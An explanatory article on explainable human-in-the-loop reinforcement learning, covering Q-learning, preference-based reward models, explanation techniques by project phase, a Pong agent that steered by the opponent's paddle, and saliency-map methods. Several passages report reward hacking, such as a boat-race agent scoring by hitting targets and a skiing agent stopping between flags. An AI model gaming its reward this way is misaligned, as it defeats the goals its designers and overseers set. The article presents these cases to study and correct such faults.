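# Which explanation techniques suit human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, by phase and human role

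## Background: how people take part in reinforcement learning, and what an explanation of an agent is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. Engineers use it to play video games, control robots and train chatbots. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, people shape, correct, judge or work with the agent. Explainable reinforcement learning, a related field, tries to make an agent's behaviour understandable to people. The two fields overlap whenever someone has to make a decision about an agent whose workings nobody can read directly, such as whether its reward is right, which of two behaviours is better, whether to use it outside the simulator, or whether to take its advice.

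### A robot at a fork

In this made-up example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel reaches a fork in the path. The left branch crosses a courtyard and takes 3 minutes. The right branch follows the pavement and takes 6. Because it has rained, the robot has a 30% chance, if it goes left, of getting stuck in a puddle at the far end of the courtyard until someone pulls it out. Its designers give it +10 for a delivery, −1 for every minute on the way and −20 for getting stuck.

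The state is everything the robot has to go on at a given moment: its position, the camera image, the battery level. Its possible actions are left and right. The reward is the number it receives after each step, and the policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. What the robot tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the whole trip. (Most systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less; the example leaves this out.) The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the return the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Ignoring the time a rescue takes:

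Q(left) = 10 − 3 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Q(right) = 10 − 6 = 4

So the robot goes right. It would lose 1 point in the first minute on either branch, so only the later rewards give it a reason to prefer the right one.

Nobody hands the robot these values. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the agent corrects its estimate after every step:

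new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + best Q-value in the next state − old estimate)

Suppose the robot was lucky in the courtyard at first and estimates the value of the left branch at 7. Then it gets stuck in the puddle a few times, and its estimate for the spot one minute into the courtyard falls from 8 to 3. The next time it turns left, it receives a reward of −1 for the first minute and reaches that spot. At a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the left branch drops from 7 to 7 + 0.1 × (−1 + 3 − 7) = 6.5. Over enough trips, the penalty for getting stuck is carried back to the estimate at the fork, which settles around 1. With a handful of states, a person could read the resulting table of Q-values. A robot that works from camera images needs a neural network to approximate the table, and a person can't read the network that way.

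### What people do, and what the agent receives

The robot's designers have already taken part by choosing the +10 and −20 rewards. People can also take part in many other ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) cover most of them. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) adds the decision to let an agent leave the simulator.

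| Way of taking part | What the person does | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the reward | Writes the rule that turns events into numbers | A reward at each step |
| Giving good/bad feedback | Presses "+" or "−" while watching | A positive or negative signal about recent actions |
| Advising actions | Names the action to take now | An action to carry out and learn from |
| Comparing behaviours | Watches two clips and picks the better one | A reward from a model that learned from such picks |
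| Demonstrating | Steers the robot through a delivery | States and actions to imitate, or from which to infer a reward |
| Intervening | Blocks a move, takes over or presses stop | A penalty, a replacement action or a trip that breaks off |
| Approving for release | Watches the agent in simulation and judges it ready | No lesson, only a change from simulator to real world |
| Working alongside | Shares the task with the agent | The person's own moves, sometimes facial expressions too |

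Designing a reward is harder than it looks. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that was supposed to win a boat race but found that it scored more by hitting targets along the track than by heading for the finish. This is called reward hacking. Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping, but this can open new loopholes. If the robot is rewarded for each metre it moves towards the house, it may roll back and forth to collect the same reward repeatedly. Abel and colleagues describe a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a score, such as minus the distance to the house, and rewards the robot only for the change in that score. Moving a metre away then cancels the reward for moving a metre closer, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth, and the best policy is the same as it was without the extra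 reward.

Feedback by button poses a different difficulty because the agent's designers have to decide what a press means. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast two well-known methods that interpret the same press differently. TAMER treats it as a measure of how good the action is in absolute terms, while COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action is than what the agent usually does. People also react late, when the robot has already moved on, and give less feedback as they tire.

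Interventions carry even less information. In one example from Abel and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava pits worth −200. When it tries to step into the lava, the person blocks the move, leaves it on its square and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that a person was involved, let alone a reason. This can still work well. They prove that if a person's estimates of the Q-values are never off by more than some amount β, then blocking every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best one never removes the truly best action, and it keeps any remaining mistake within 4β. (For their experiments they wrote programs to stand in for the person, because a real one would have slowed training too much.)

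### Turning comparisons into a reward

Hardly anyone could write down a reward for "drives considerately", but most people can watch two clips and pick the more considerate one. A reward model turns such picks into numbers. It is a learned function that takes a piece of behaviour and returns a score, and the usual way to fit it rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

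where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two clips. Suppose the model gives 2.0 to clip A, in which the robot waits for a pedestrian, and 0.5 to clip B, in which it squeezes past. The difference is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Only the difference counts, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out: scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%.

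To train the model, engineers collect many answered pairs. For each pair, they penalise the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual pick. The penalty is 0.20 if the person picks A and 1.70 if the person picks B, in which case the scores have to change much more. Some systems also accept a tie. *RENEW* (2026), a method for repairing an agent's learned model of its environment, treats "equally preferred" as half a pick each way, which pulls the two scores together. Since a clip's score is the sum of its steps' scores, the fitted model can reward single steps, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent on those rewards. People compare clips of the agent's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

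With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. Engineers typically take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number per answer. Lambert describes learning from preferences as one part of how developers now finish training language models, alongside training on tasks where a program can check the answer.

The main weakness of a comparison is that it records which clip is better but not why. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work showing that reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons are prone to rewarding the wrong feature. If the considerate clips all come from sunny days, the model may give high scores for sunshine instead of considerate behaviour.

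### Explanations and readable policies

Everything in the table is communication from the person to the agent. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also considers communication from the agent to the person, and notes a tension in it. An explanation should have high fidelity, meaning that it accurately reflects what the agent computes, but it should also be comprehensible, which requires abstraction and leaving things out.

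Researchers don't agree on how explanation differs from interpretability. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) contrasts Zachary Lipton, who treats explanation as interpretability after the fact, with Tim Miller, who treats the two words as synonyms. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, still list the difference among the field's open questions. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the most usable distinction in many papers. Under this distinction, a policy is interpretable if a person can read the policy itself, while an explanation is something made for a person about a policy, whether or not the policy is readable.

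Explanations differ in scope. One may cover a single decision (why the robot went right at this fork today) or the agent's whole behaviour (how the robot deals with wet ground). Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers adds an intermediate scope, a particular sequence of moves.

Explanations also differ in timing. A built-in explanation comes from a policy that its designers restricted to a readable form from the start, such as a small decision tree. For an after-the-fact explanation, the designers train whatever performs best and explain it later, sometimes by fitting a readable copy. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a copy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) points out that a person who reads the copy is reading an approximation, while the agent still runs the original. Readable policies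 have drawbacks too. Decision trees can split on only one feature at a time, and some richer formats demand a lot of mental effort, or cognitive load, before a newcomer can use them.

The robot's right turn looks quite different in each of the main forms.

- A saliency map shades the parts of the camera image that most affected the choice. The puddle lights up. This answers "what in the input mattered?"
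- A counterfactual explanation gives the change that would have flipped the decision. Had the risk of getting stuck been below 15%, the robot would have gone left.
- A decision rule reads, for example, "if the courtyard is wet, go right; otherwise go left". It covers this trip and also predicts the next one.
- A policy summary is a short selection of clips: the robot at this fork after rain, at a busy crossing, on a low battery. It hardly explains the turn. It conveys what sort of driver the robot is, usually by picking moments where a lot hangs on the choice.
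- Reward decomposition splits each Q-value into named parts. Right against left, delivery counts 10 and 10, time −6 and −3, getting stuck 0 and −6. The robot gave up three points of time to avoid a risk worth six.
- Plain text might read "Taking the pavement because the courtyard is wet". It can carry the content of any other form, and it is the easiest to take in. Milani and colleagues warn about systems that learn such sentences from reasons people wrote down, since the result can be plausible without having anything to do with the agent's computation.

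Many of these techniques were developed for image classifiers and leave out information that matters for agents, as the saliency map shows most clearly. A classifier's label has no effect on which picture comes next, so a heatmap over the picture is a reasonable explanation of the label. The robot's action determines what it will see and earn for the next several minutes, and those later rewards are the reason for the action. The shaded puddle doesn't show whether the robot avoids puddles because it would lose 20 points, has learned to avoid reflections, or seeks water and turned right for some other reason. Milani and colleagues make the general point that methods modelled on those for classifiers explain single actions in the immediate state and convey nothing about plans or subtasks. They urge researchers to make more use of rewards, the effects of actions and behaviour over time, all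 of which classifiers lack.

The robot computes its Q-values from the current state, so any information it uses about later trouble must come from something in that state. The heatmap may well highlight the right spot, but it doesn't show the consequence that makes the spot matter.

How much that omission matters depends on the audience. A designer who suspects that −20 is too harsh can act on a reward decomposition by changing the number. The customer waiting for the parcel has no control over the rewards and probably wants the sentence. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also separates explanations by audience and holds that those meant for users must use high-level terms. A 2024 proposal goes further and matches techniques to four phases of a project and three kinds of user. Evidence for any such matching has to come from tests with people, but only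 12 of the 49 papers that Milani and colleagues surveyed included a user study. They add that asking participants whether an explanation was useful is not enough, because people can like an explanation and still misunderstand the agent.

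## A 2024 proposal that matches explanations to four phases

In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that all reinforcement learning involves people, even when the finished agent works alone, and that these people need different things from an explanation. For the delivery robot, they include whoever chose its rewards, whoever trains it and judges whether it is ready, and whoever is waiting for the parcel. The paper is part survey and part position paper, collecting existing explanation techniques and recommending some of them for each phase of a project. The researchers ran no experiment to test the recommendations, and they point out that some of the techniques aren't ready for production.

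### Phases, loops and users

In development, RL specialists define what the agent observes, which actions it can take and what earns it reward. In training, which the paper calls "agent learning", domain experts guide the agent with feedback, advice, preferences or demonstrations while the specialists monitor it. In evaluation, both groups test the trained agent. In deployment, end users work with it, and developers decide whether it keeps learning, stays as it is or needs retraining because its environment has changed.

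Ideally, a project goes through these phases once, in order. Returns to an earlier phase start at evaluation, when people can approve the agent, send it back to training, or conclude that they defined the problem badly and go back to development. It isn't entirely clear who makes this decision, because Retzlaff and colleagues give it to developers and project owners in one sentence and to the domain expert in the next.

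The 2024 proposal adapts its four phases from life-cycle models in software engineering and machine learning. It drops requirements gathering and data handling, adds a training stage, and merges deployment with monitoring. *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023), by one of the proposal's co-authors, lists five phases: identifying a problem worth solving with reinforcement learning, formulating it, learning, deciding to deploy, and maintenance. The 2024 proposal has no phase for asking whether reinforcement learning is the right tool.

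It also has fewer kinds of people. Retzlaff and colleagues distinguish three:

- The RL specialist can build an agent and interpret its machinery.
- The domain expert has experience and authority in the field where the agent will work, but lacks the technical background to understand it fully.
- The end user buys or uses the finished product and, by their definition, can't judge whether a policy is correct.

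Taylor described five groups, including laypeople, and considered all of them useful for speeding up an agent's learning. A layperson can't demonstrate how to fly a plane but can press "good" or "bad", or pick the better of two clips. The 2024 scheme gives explanations during training only to domain experts and RL specialists, so it has no obvious place for a layperson who trains an agent.

### Requirements in each phase

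The proposal also distinguishes one-way explanation, in which the person only receives the system's explanation, from two-way explanation, in which the person can also ask questions or give feedback. This exchange may improve the agent and lead to a new explanation. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend two-way explanation from training onward, though they concede that the technical effort will sometimes rule it out.

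| | Development | Training | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives explanations | RL specialists | Domain experts, RL specialists | Domain experts, RL specialists | End users |
| What people do | Define the problem; design states, actions, reward and model | Give feedback, advice, preferences and demonstrations | Examine single decisions and overall behaviour; test limits and safety; decide on release | Put the agent to use, set its goal and context, work with it |
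| What explanations must be like | Comparable across versions; simple for a quick look, exhaustive for a deep one | Understandable to domain experts; quick enough for fluent interaction | Summaries that scale to large models, allow comparison with the untrained agent and make sense to domain experts | Fast, clear, concise, unobtrusive, understandable to end users |
| Recommended techniques | Interpretable policies, causal models, counterfactuals, policy queries, decision rules | Counterfactuals, text in the user's language, saliency maps | Policy summaries in words, rules or code; graphs | Saliency maps, bounding boxes, dendrograms, text, lights and sounds |
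| Direction | One-way is enough | Two-way | Two-way | Two-way |
| Measures | Fidelity | Fidelity, relevancy, performance | Fidelity, relevancy, cognitive load | All four |

A policy query is a question for the agent, such as "when do you do X?". A bounding box is a rectangle around an object that the agent has recognised. A dendrogram is a branching diagram that groups similar items.

Retzlaff and colleagues consider two-way explanation essential in every phase except development, because domain experts and end users join only later. During development, a specialist wants a quick look at the agent after each change and a slower, detailed look at a few snapshots of it. The quick look needs explanations that take little computation and are easy to read. The detailed look can take more time and effort, provided its fidelity is high. Because the specialist already knows how the system works,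 Retzlaff and colleagues prefer simple methods with little overhead for both.

Retzlaff and colleagues consider deployment the most demanding phase because none of the requirements can be relaxed. Specialists in development have time and computing power. Domain experts in training need fast answers but can accept shallow ones, since others inspect the agent more thoroughly before and after. During evaluation, people need thorough explanations and can wait for them. An end user needs an explanation that is true, relevant, fast and easy to take in, often while doing something else. If a self-driving car's explanation arrives several seconds late, it is too late to intervene. Retzlaff and colleagues also cite a study of on-screen guides for learning gestures, which can help at first but harm long-term performance. They conclude that users should get explanations on demand and be able to switch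 them off.

Retzlaff and colleagues repeat an earlier survey's warning that explanations of a network that isn't fully trained are unreliable, because it doesn't yet behave coherently enough for there to be much to explain. This is a problem in the training phase, when the domain expert has to work with a half-trained agent. As a partial remedy, they suggest pre-training the agent before people get involved. A person who has to choose between two ways of moving can then compare two meaningful attempts instead of two sets of random movements.

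### How to quantify the four measures

The four measures come from Milani and colleagues. Retzlaff and colleagues add ways to quantify them, mostly taken from another survey of evaluation methods. Some of these methods change what is being measured.

Fidelity has the most developed tests. One deletes the agent's input features one at a time and checks whether its output changes most for the features that the explanation ranks highest. If the explanation is itself a model that makes predictions, such as a readable copy of the policy, another test takes the average squared difference between its predictions and the agent's. Suppose a copy of the delivery robot's policy assigns a value of 2 to the left branch and 4 to the right, while the robot's own values are 1 and 4. The squared differences are 1 and 0, so the error is 0.5. A lower error means closer agreement, but even a tiny error can change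 the choice when two actions have nearly equal values.

The proposal's third test is to run the model on artificial data with known correct answers. As described, this checks the agent more than the explanation, because an explanation can be faithful to how the agent reached its answers even if every answer is wrong.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test that suits agents better. Researchers remove the pixels or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. If two explanations mark the same number of pixels, the one whose pixels cause the larger drop when removed has the higher fidelity. The test captures effects on the agent's later success, which matter more than a change in a single output.

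Milani and colleagues define performance as the standard score for the task, such as the share of parcels delivered. Retzlaff and colleagues first repeat that definition but then quantify performance as the time it takes to generate an explanation, in milliseconds. Speed matters in training and deployment, but a project that recorded only milliseconds wouldn't find out whether people and agent did the job any better.

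To measure relevancy, they propose a survey that asks users whether the explanation was relevant to the task. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, agree with Milani and colleagues that such ratings aren't enough. They suggest also testing whether a person who has seen the explanation can predict the agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or find the change to the situation that would alter its decision. These tests have limits too. For example, an explanation that contains the agent's next action would give away the answer to the first test.

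Cognitive load is the hardest to measure, and the proposal estimates it from two properties of the explanation rather than from the person's effort. Compactness is the explanation's size, measured as the number of features it mentions, the length of the path through a decision tree, or the reduction compared with the complete data. Redundancy is the overlap between the explanation's parts. Both are easy to compute but can miss differences in effort, since three unfamiliar features may well be harder to understand than six familiar ones.

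Researchers can also ask people directly how demanding they found a task. In a user study for *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants who had received explanations reported a significantly lower load on a standard workload questionnaire. The two groups' average times hardly differed (3.55 with explanations and 3.68 without), so time alone would have shown no benefit. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using time taken as a stand-in for cognitive load, but warn that it is very noisy.

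### A robot in the forest

Retzlaff and colleagues use one hypothetical example in all four phases. A robot has to reach a given spot in a forest, do a job such as identifying tree species, cope with difficult terrain, and interact with its operator and anyone else nearby.

The main danger in development is a basic mistake that nobody notices, such as a badly specified reward that spoils the robot's navigation. The proposal recommends writing the policy as blocks of code, since developers already read code, and letting developers ask why the robot stopped and what it treated as an obstacle. A graph of the environment, with points of interest as nodes, would show whether the robot's map matches the real landscape. Because explanations won't reveal every error, the proposal also recommends that specialists consult domain experts and check performance figures to see whether the reward fits the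 goal. Oddly, the ten techniques it compares don't include reward decomposition, which would help a developer find a badly specified reward.

In the training phase, the robot works outdoors with a domain expert. Saliency maps show what the robot is looking at, and the expert can tell it whether a path is passable. When the robot is unsure, it slows down and highlights the problem on its display, giving the expert time to step in where help is most useful. The robot can also learn by imitation as it follows the expert along a route.

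For evaluation, the team tries the robot in different environments and makes deliberate mistakes, such as sending it to a place it can't reach. A graph of the robot's policy lets developers and foresters check its behaviour together and compare versions. A person can check ten blocks of policy code but will struggle with a hundred, so size becomes a problem in this phase. Retzlaff and colleagues also recommend estimates of the robot's uncertainty, which can reveal blind spots, and a shield, which keeps the robot within predefined limits whether or not anyone understands its behaviour.

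Once deployed, the robot uses simple visual cues to show what it is about to do and a warning light or alarm to show that it is uncertain. An operator who wants to know more can connect a display to see what the robot perceives, or read a short justification of its action and correct the robot. The proposal also includes a start-up routine, like the warning lights that come on briefly when a car starts, so that the operator can check that everything works.

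They compare the ten techniques with this robot in mind:

| Technique | Use in the forest | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Shows how the robot could change its path to avoid an obstacle | People grasp contrasts easily and can respond quickly | Complex agents take many queries to understand |
| Policy query | Lets the operator ask why the robot chose a route | People can explore the agent's decisions | Hard to build; may not cover the whole of its behaviour |
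| Policy summary | Describes the robot's overall strategy for reaching its target | Gives an overview and can expose unintended behaviour | Can oversimplify; doesn't explain single actions |
| Decision rules | Give the limits on distance, time and energy that trigger a new route | Easy to read | Can miss complex interactions |
| Text | Tells the operator or bystanders what the robot is doing and why | Needs no technical knowledge | May need an advanced language model, or highlighting alongside |
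| Saliency map | Highlights obstacles or tree species in the camera image | Fast and cheap to compute | Misses relationships between features; can mislead and create false trust |
| Graph | Links possible routes to terrain conditions | Shows complex relationships as a whole | Unwieldy when large; suits experts better than end users |
| Dendrogram | Groups similar tree species | Compact view of a hierarchy | Needs domain knowledge; small changes in the data can redraw it |
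| Bounding boxes | Frame the objects that the robot has identified | Quick to compute and understand | Best suited to images; size and position affect interpretation |
| Lights and sounds | Alert people to the robot's presence and actions | Convey intent in real time | Risk of overload; complex intentions need text or pictures too |

Some of these uses don't explain a decision. A path around an obstacle is a plan, whereas a counterfactual explanation would be something like "had the fallen trunk been a metre further left, the robot would have driven straight on". The dendrogram helps the robot sort trees but doesn't explain why it acts as it does. The bystander also doesn't fit any of the three types of user, since someone out for a walk hasn't bought the robot, may know nothing about forestry, and needs to know only where the robot is about to go.

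### No strict assignment

Retzlaff and colleagues reject a strict separation of techniques by phase. They write that the right technique depends on how people take part, what type of user they are, which direction the explanation runs in, which aspect of the agent is being explained (its architecture, decision-making or perception) and what the task is. The phase is a convenient shorthand because these factors tend to change together as a project progresses.

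They don't always change together, though. Suppose the forestry robot drives into a stream a year after its release. The project is in deployment, but the person asking what went wrong is a specialist who wants a slow and exhaustive explanation, as in development. The deployment column lists only end users. Gyevnar and Towers avoid this problem because they sort explanations by purpose. They count checks before release and fault investigations afterwards as debugging, and treat work alongside a deployed agent as a separate purpose, teaming.

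Retzlaff and colleagues come close to a similar grouping themselves. They note that evaluation uses many of the same techniques as development, and that explanations in deployment should highlight the agent's perception and decisions, as in training. So the four phases may call for only two kinds of explanation, one for people who inspect an agent and one for people who interact with it.

### Problems with the recommendations

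The advice on saliency maps is hard to defend. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that these maps can create false trust. For evaluation, they advise caution because a map shows where the agent is looking but not how it decides, and because people tend to see in it what they already believe. For deployment, they recommend saliency maps without repeating the warning, even though the stated focus of that phase is building the user's trust. A specialist who doubts a map can run further tests, but the end user, as they define the role, can't judge whether the policy is right and so has the least protection against a misleading map.

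Saliency maps are fast, and people can take them in at a glance. Retzlaff and colleagues also describe a driving system that highlights a traffic light and adds a text explanation of the decision to stop, which is more informative than the highlight or the text alone. But saliency maps can still mislead, and Milani and colleagues report that researchers consider them insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from them are so subjective.

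The paper contradicts itself more openly on interaction. It calls development "the only phase where interactivity is not required", but a few pages later, discussing the same phase, Retzlaff and colleagues complain that "a lack of interactivity and comparability" hinders a thorough evaluation of the agent, and they hope for interactive summaries in future. They also recommend policy queries for development, which let a person ask follow-up questions and are therefore two-way by their own definition. These statements could be consistent if "not required" means "useful but not yet worth the effort". That position would be reasonable, but it would depend on how much effort the tools take, and developers would want two-way explanation as soon as it took little.

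In the development and evaluation phases, the proposal requires explanations that let people compare versions of the agent, though it notes that few techniques offer this. It has no such requirement for training, where comparison would also help, since a domain expert who has been correcting a robot would presumably like to know whether it improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) identifies this as a neglected question, because researchers have focused more on how agents learn from people than on how people can tell whether their feedback improved the policy.

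The proposal's most general weakness is its evidence. The evidence is better for training, where it includes experiments in which feedback came with explanations. For deployment, Retzlaff and colleagues find only a few suitable techniques, and several of their examples don't involve agents that choose actions. The case for dendrograms rests on a classroom dashboard of student performance and on estimates of how long industrial machines will last. They criticize most work on explainable AI for reflecting what researchers assumed to be a good explanation, without regard to users' preferences and expertise, but the same objection applies to much of their own table. They had little evidence to draw on. Milani and colleagues found a shortage of user studies, and Saulières finds the same in a larger set of papers, where only 55 of 238 included one. Only 55 papers compared their method with another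 on explainability, and without such comparisons it is hard to justify recommending one technique over another.

### Sorting by phase or by target

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) had already organised the subject around why a system needs an explanation, who it is for, what form it takes, when people see it and how to evaluate it. Its "when" means before, during or after a task, whereas Retzlaff and colleagues mean a stage of the whole project. Its "who" includes parties outside the system as well as regular and expert users, so it could cover the walker in the forest.

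Saulières's survey instead classifies methods by the explanation itself, first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence or a single action) and then by how they explain it, for example with a readable policy or a summary. The user and the phase play no part in the classification, so saliency maps have one fixed place, among the methods that explain a single action by the importance of input features. The proposal places them in training, deployment and, with a warning, evaluation.

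A researcher who wants to know what methods exist for explaining single actions will find Saulières's scheme more useful. The proposal better suits a project leader who soon has to show an explanation to a forester, because it describes what a forester can understand and has to decide. However, it gives little help in choosing between two methods of the same kind.

Sorting explanations by target also shows a gap that sorting by phase does not, which is that few works explain sequences of actions. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences. Retzlaff and colleagues ask domain experts to evaluate an agent's individual decisions and its overall behaviour, but not sequences of actions. Yet if the forestry robot makes a long detour, the forester will probably ask about the detour, which is neither a single action nor the whole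 policy.

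## Development: finding out that a Pong agent watched the opponent instead of the ball

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and each scores when the ball gets past the other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that agents can beat the built-in opponent by 16 or 17 points, in a game played to 21, while steering by the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Such an agent looks finished if judged only by its score.

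The RL specialists who found the fault during development could change the agent's inputs, reward and architecture. The explanation went only from agent to human. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend interpretable policies and decision rules for this phase, and the team used both.

### A policy built from named quantities

Delfosse and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on nine Atari games. The ordinary kind, a deep network, takes in four black-and-white frames and puts out an action. The other kind, which they call a SCoBot, has to pass everything it knows through quantities that people have named, an arrangement known as a concept bottleneck. It works in steps:

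1. An object extractor turns the picture into a list of objects (player's paddle, enemy's paddle, ball), each with its position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small network learns by reinforcement to choose actions from these numbers. A decision tree then learns to imitate the network and takes its place.

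Because the tree itself plays the game, a developer who reads it is reading the actual policy. For one Pong position, the researchers followed the path through the tree and found that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball.

The researchers understood this only after they looked at how the enemy moves. The game's programmers had made it follow the ball's height with a small delay. When the researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6%. The enemy's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, since the ball flickers on the screen.

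### Confirming the fault and fixing it

To check their interpretation, they ran the trained agents on two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. In the other, it stops moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play.

This was predictable for the SCoBot, which had lost its main input. The deep network's collapse was the new finding, because the tree had explained only the SCoBot and nobody had been able to read the network. The network might have failed only because the picture looked unfamiliar. The version with the lazy enemy better controls for this, since every object stays on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues count the results of both versions against the network.

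The repair was simple. They removed the enemy from the SCoBot's list of objects and trained it again.

| Player | Normal Pong | Pong with an invisible enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | Level of random play |
| SCoBot that receives the enemy's position | 17.2 | Level of random play |
| SCoBot without the enemy's position | 17.5 | Able to play |
| Human | 14.6 | – |
| Random play | −20.7 | – |

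The normal scores before and after the repair are practically the same (each varies by nearly two points), so a developer who watched only the score would have had no reason to suspect a fault and couldn't have told that it was fixed. The retrained agent had also lost some other inputs, such as colours, so the 0.3-point difference isn't meaningful. But the retrained agent can't steer by the enemy's position, because it never receives it.

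Changing the reward also worked. When the researchers gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, it learned to play without relying on the opponent. A beginner agent with the extra reward also hit winning shots more often, about once every 820 steps instead of about once every 2,200.

Rewards of this kind can backfire. In a skiing game where the agent has to pass between pairs of flags, the researchers first rewarded closeness to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them and stay there. After they added a reward for speed, the SCoBot scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without any guidance and −4,336 for a human. Removing inputs can also backfire. In Boxing, the SCoBot scored 97.1 with all its concepts and 69.0 after the researchers pruned those they considered unimportant.

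The Pong case is strong evidence that an explanation can help researchers discover what an agent relies on. The tree led to a specific, surprising claim, and an experiment that could have refuted the claim confirmed it. But only the researchers who had built the tree read it. They ran no study with other specialists, so nobody knows how many would have noticed "distance between the paddles" and questioned it.

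### How to compute a saliency map

The researchers also made saliency maps of the deep network, which highlighted the player, the ball and the enemy. A developer would probably find that reassuring, since a good Pong player should watch all three.

The usual recipe is to spoil a small part of the input and see how much the agent's output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the current frame, which makes the agent less certain of what is there. They run the network on the original and the blurred frame and compare the raw scores that it gives to the possible actions:

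saliency of the patch = ½ × (sum of the squared changes in the action scores)

They repeat this for patches centred on every fifth pixel, enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen and lay it over the picture in colour. A second map, made the same way from the network's estimate of future reward, shows what matters for the expected score. Other methods alter the picture differently. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares blurring with covering patches in a single colour and with deleting random combinations of regions.

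The formula above adds up the changes over all actions, so it can highlight a patch because the patch affects an action the agent was never likely to take. A method by Rahul Iyer and colleagues instead measures the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object in *Explain Your Move* that this drop can be large even if the patch is irrelevant to the choice. In chess, removing a player's queen lowers the value of almost every move, including moves that don't involve the queen.

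Their own method is called SARFA, and it asks whether the chosen action lost ground relative to the others. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

share of action a = e^Q(a) / (sum of e^Q over all actions)

The first ingredient, Δp, is the chosen action's share before the change minus its share afterwards. The second, K, is 1/(1 + D), where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the change reshuffled the remaining actions among themselves. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either of them is low:

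saliency = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

The delivery robot from the first section turns right because it values the right branch at 4 and the left at 1. Suppose that hiding the puddle raises the left branch's value to 7, and that hiding the customer's house lowers both values by 5.

| Hidden object | Q(right) | Q(left) | Drop in Q(right) | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| Puddle | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.95 |
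| House | −1 | −4 | 5 | 0 |

The plain drop highlights the house and misses the puddle. SARFA correctly highlights the puddle and not the house. Without the puddle, the share of turning right falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so Δp is about 0.9. There is only one other action, so the relative shares among the other actions can't change, and K is 1.

The second ingredient is more debatable. If the robot could also wait, and waiting were worth 1, the puddle's saliency would fall to 0.71, because hiding the puddle makes the left branch much better than waiting. SARFA treats that as a sign that the puddle concerns other actions, even though the puddle explains the right turn by making the left one worse.

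Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players with ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with a SARFA map, but only 41% with the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 25% with the plain drop in Q-value. So a poor map did more harm than no map. (The paper's text describes the last method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own figures.)

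The study measures how well a map hints at the right move, not how well people understand the agent. The agent was Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead and hadn't learned by reinforcement. The participants' skill matters too, since skilled players know what to do with a highlighted bishop, but a lay viewer of a Ms. Pac-Man agent may not know how to use what is highlighted.

SARFA also has limits that matter to a developer. It works by removing things, so it can't show that an empty square was important. It tests features one at a time, which can give misleading results when they are correlated, as the ball and the enemy's paddle are.

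### What claims from saliency maps were worth

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that researchers in 11 papers had made about agents based on saliency maps. In all 46, the researchers took a bright region to be something the agent was focusing on. In 40, they went on to explain what the agent had learned. They supported only three of the claims with further experimental evidence.

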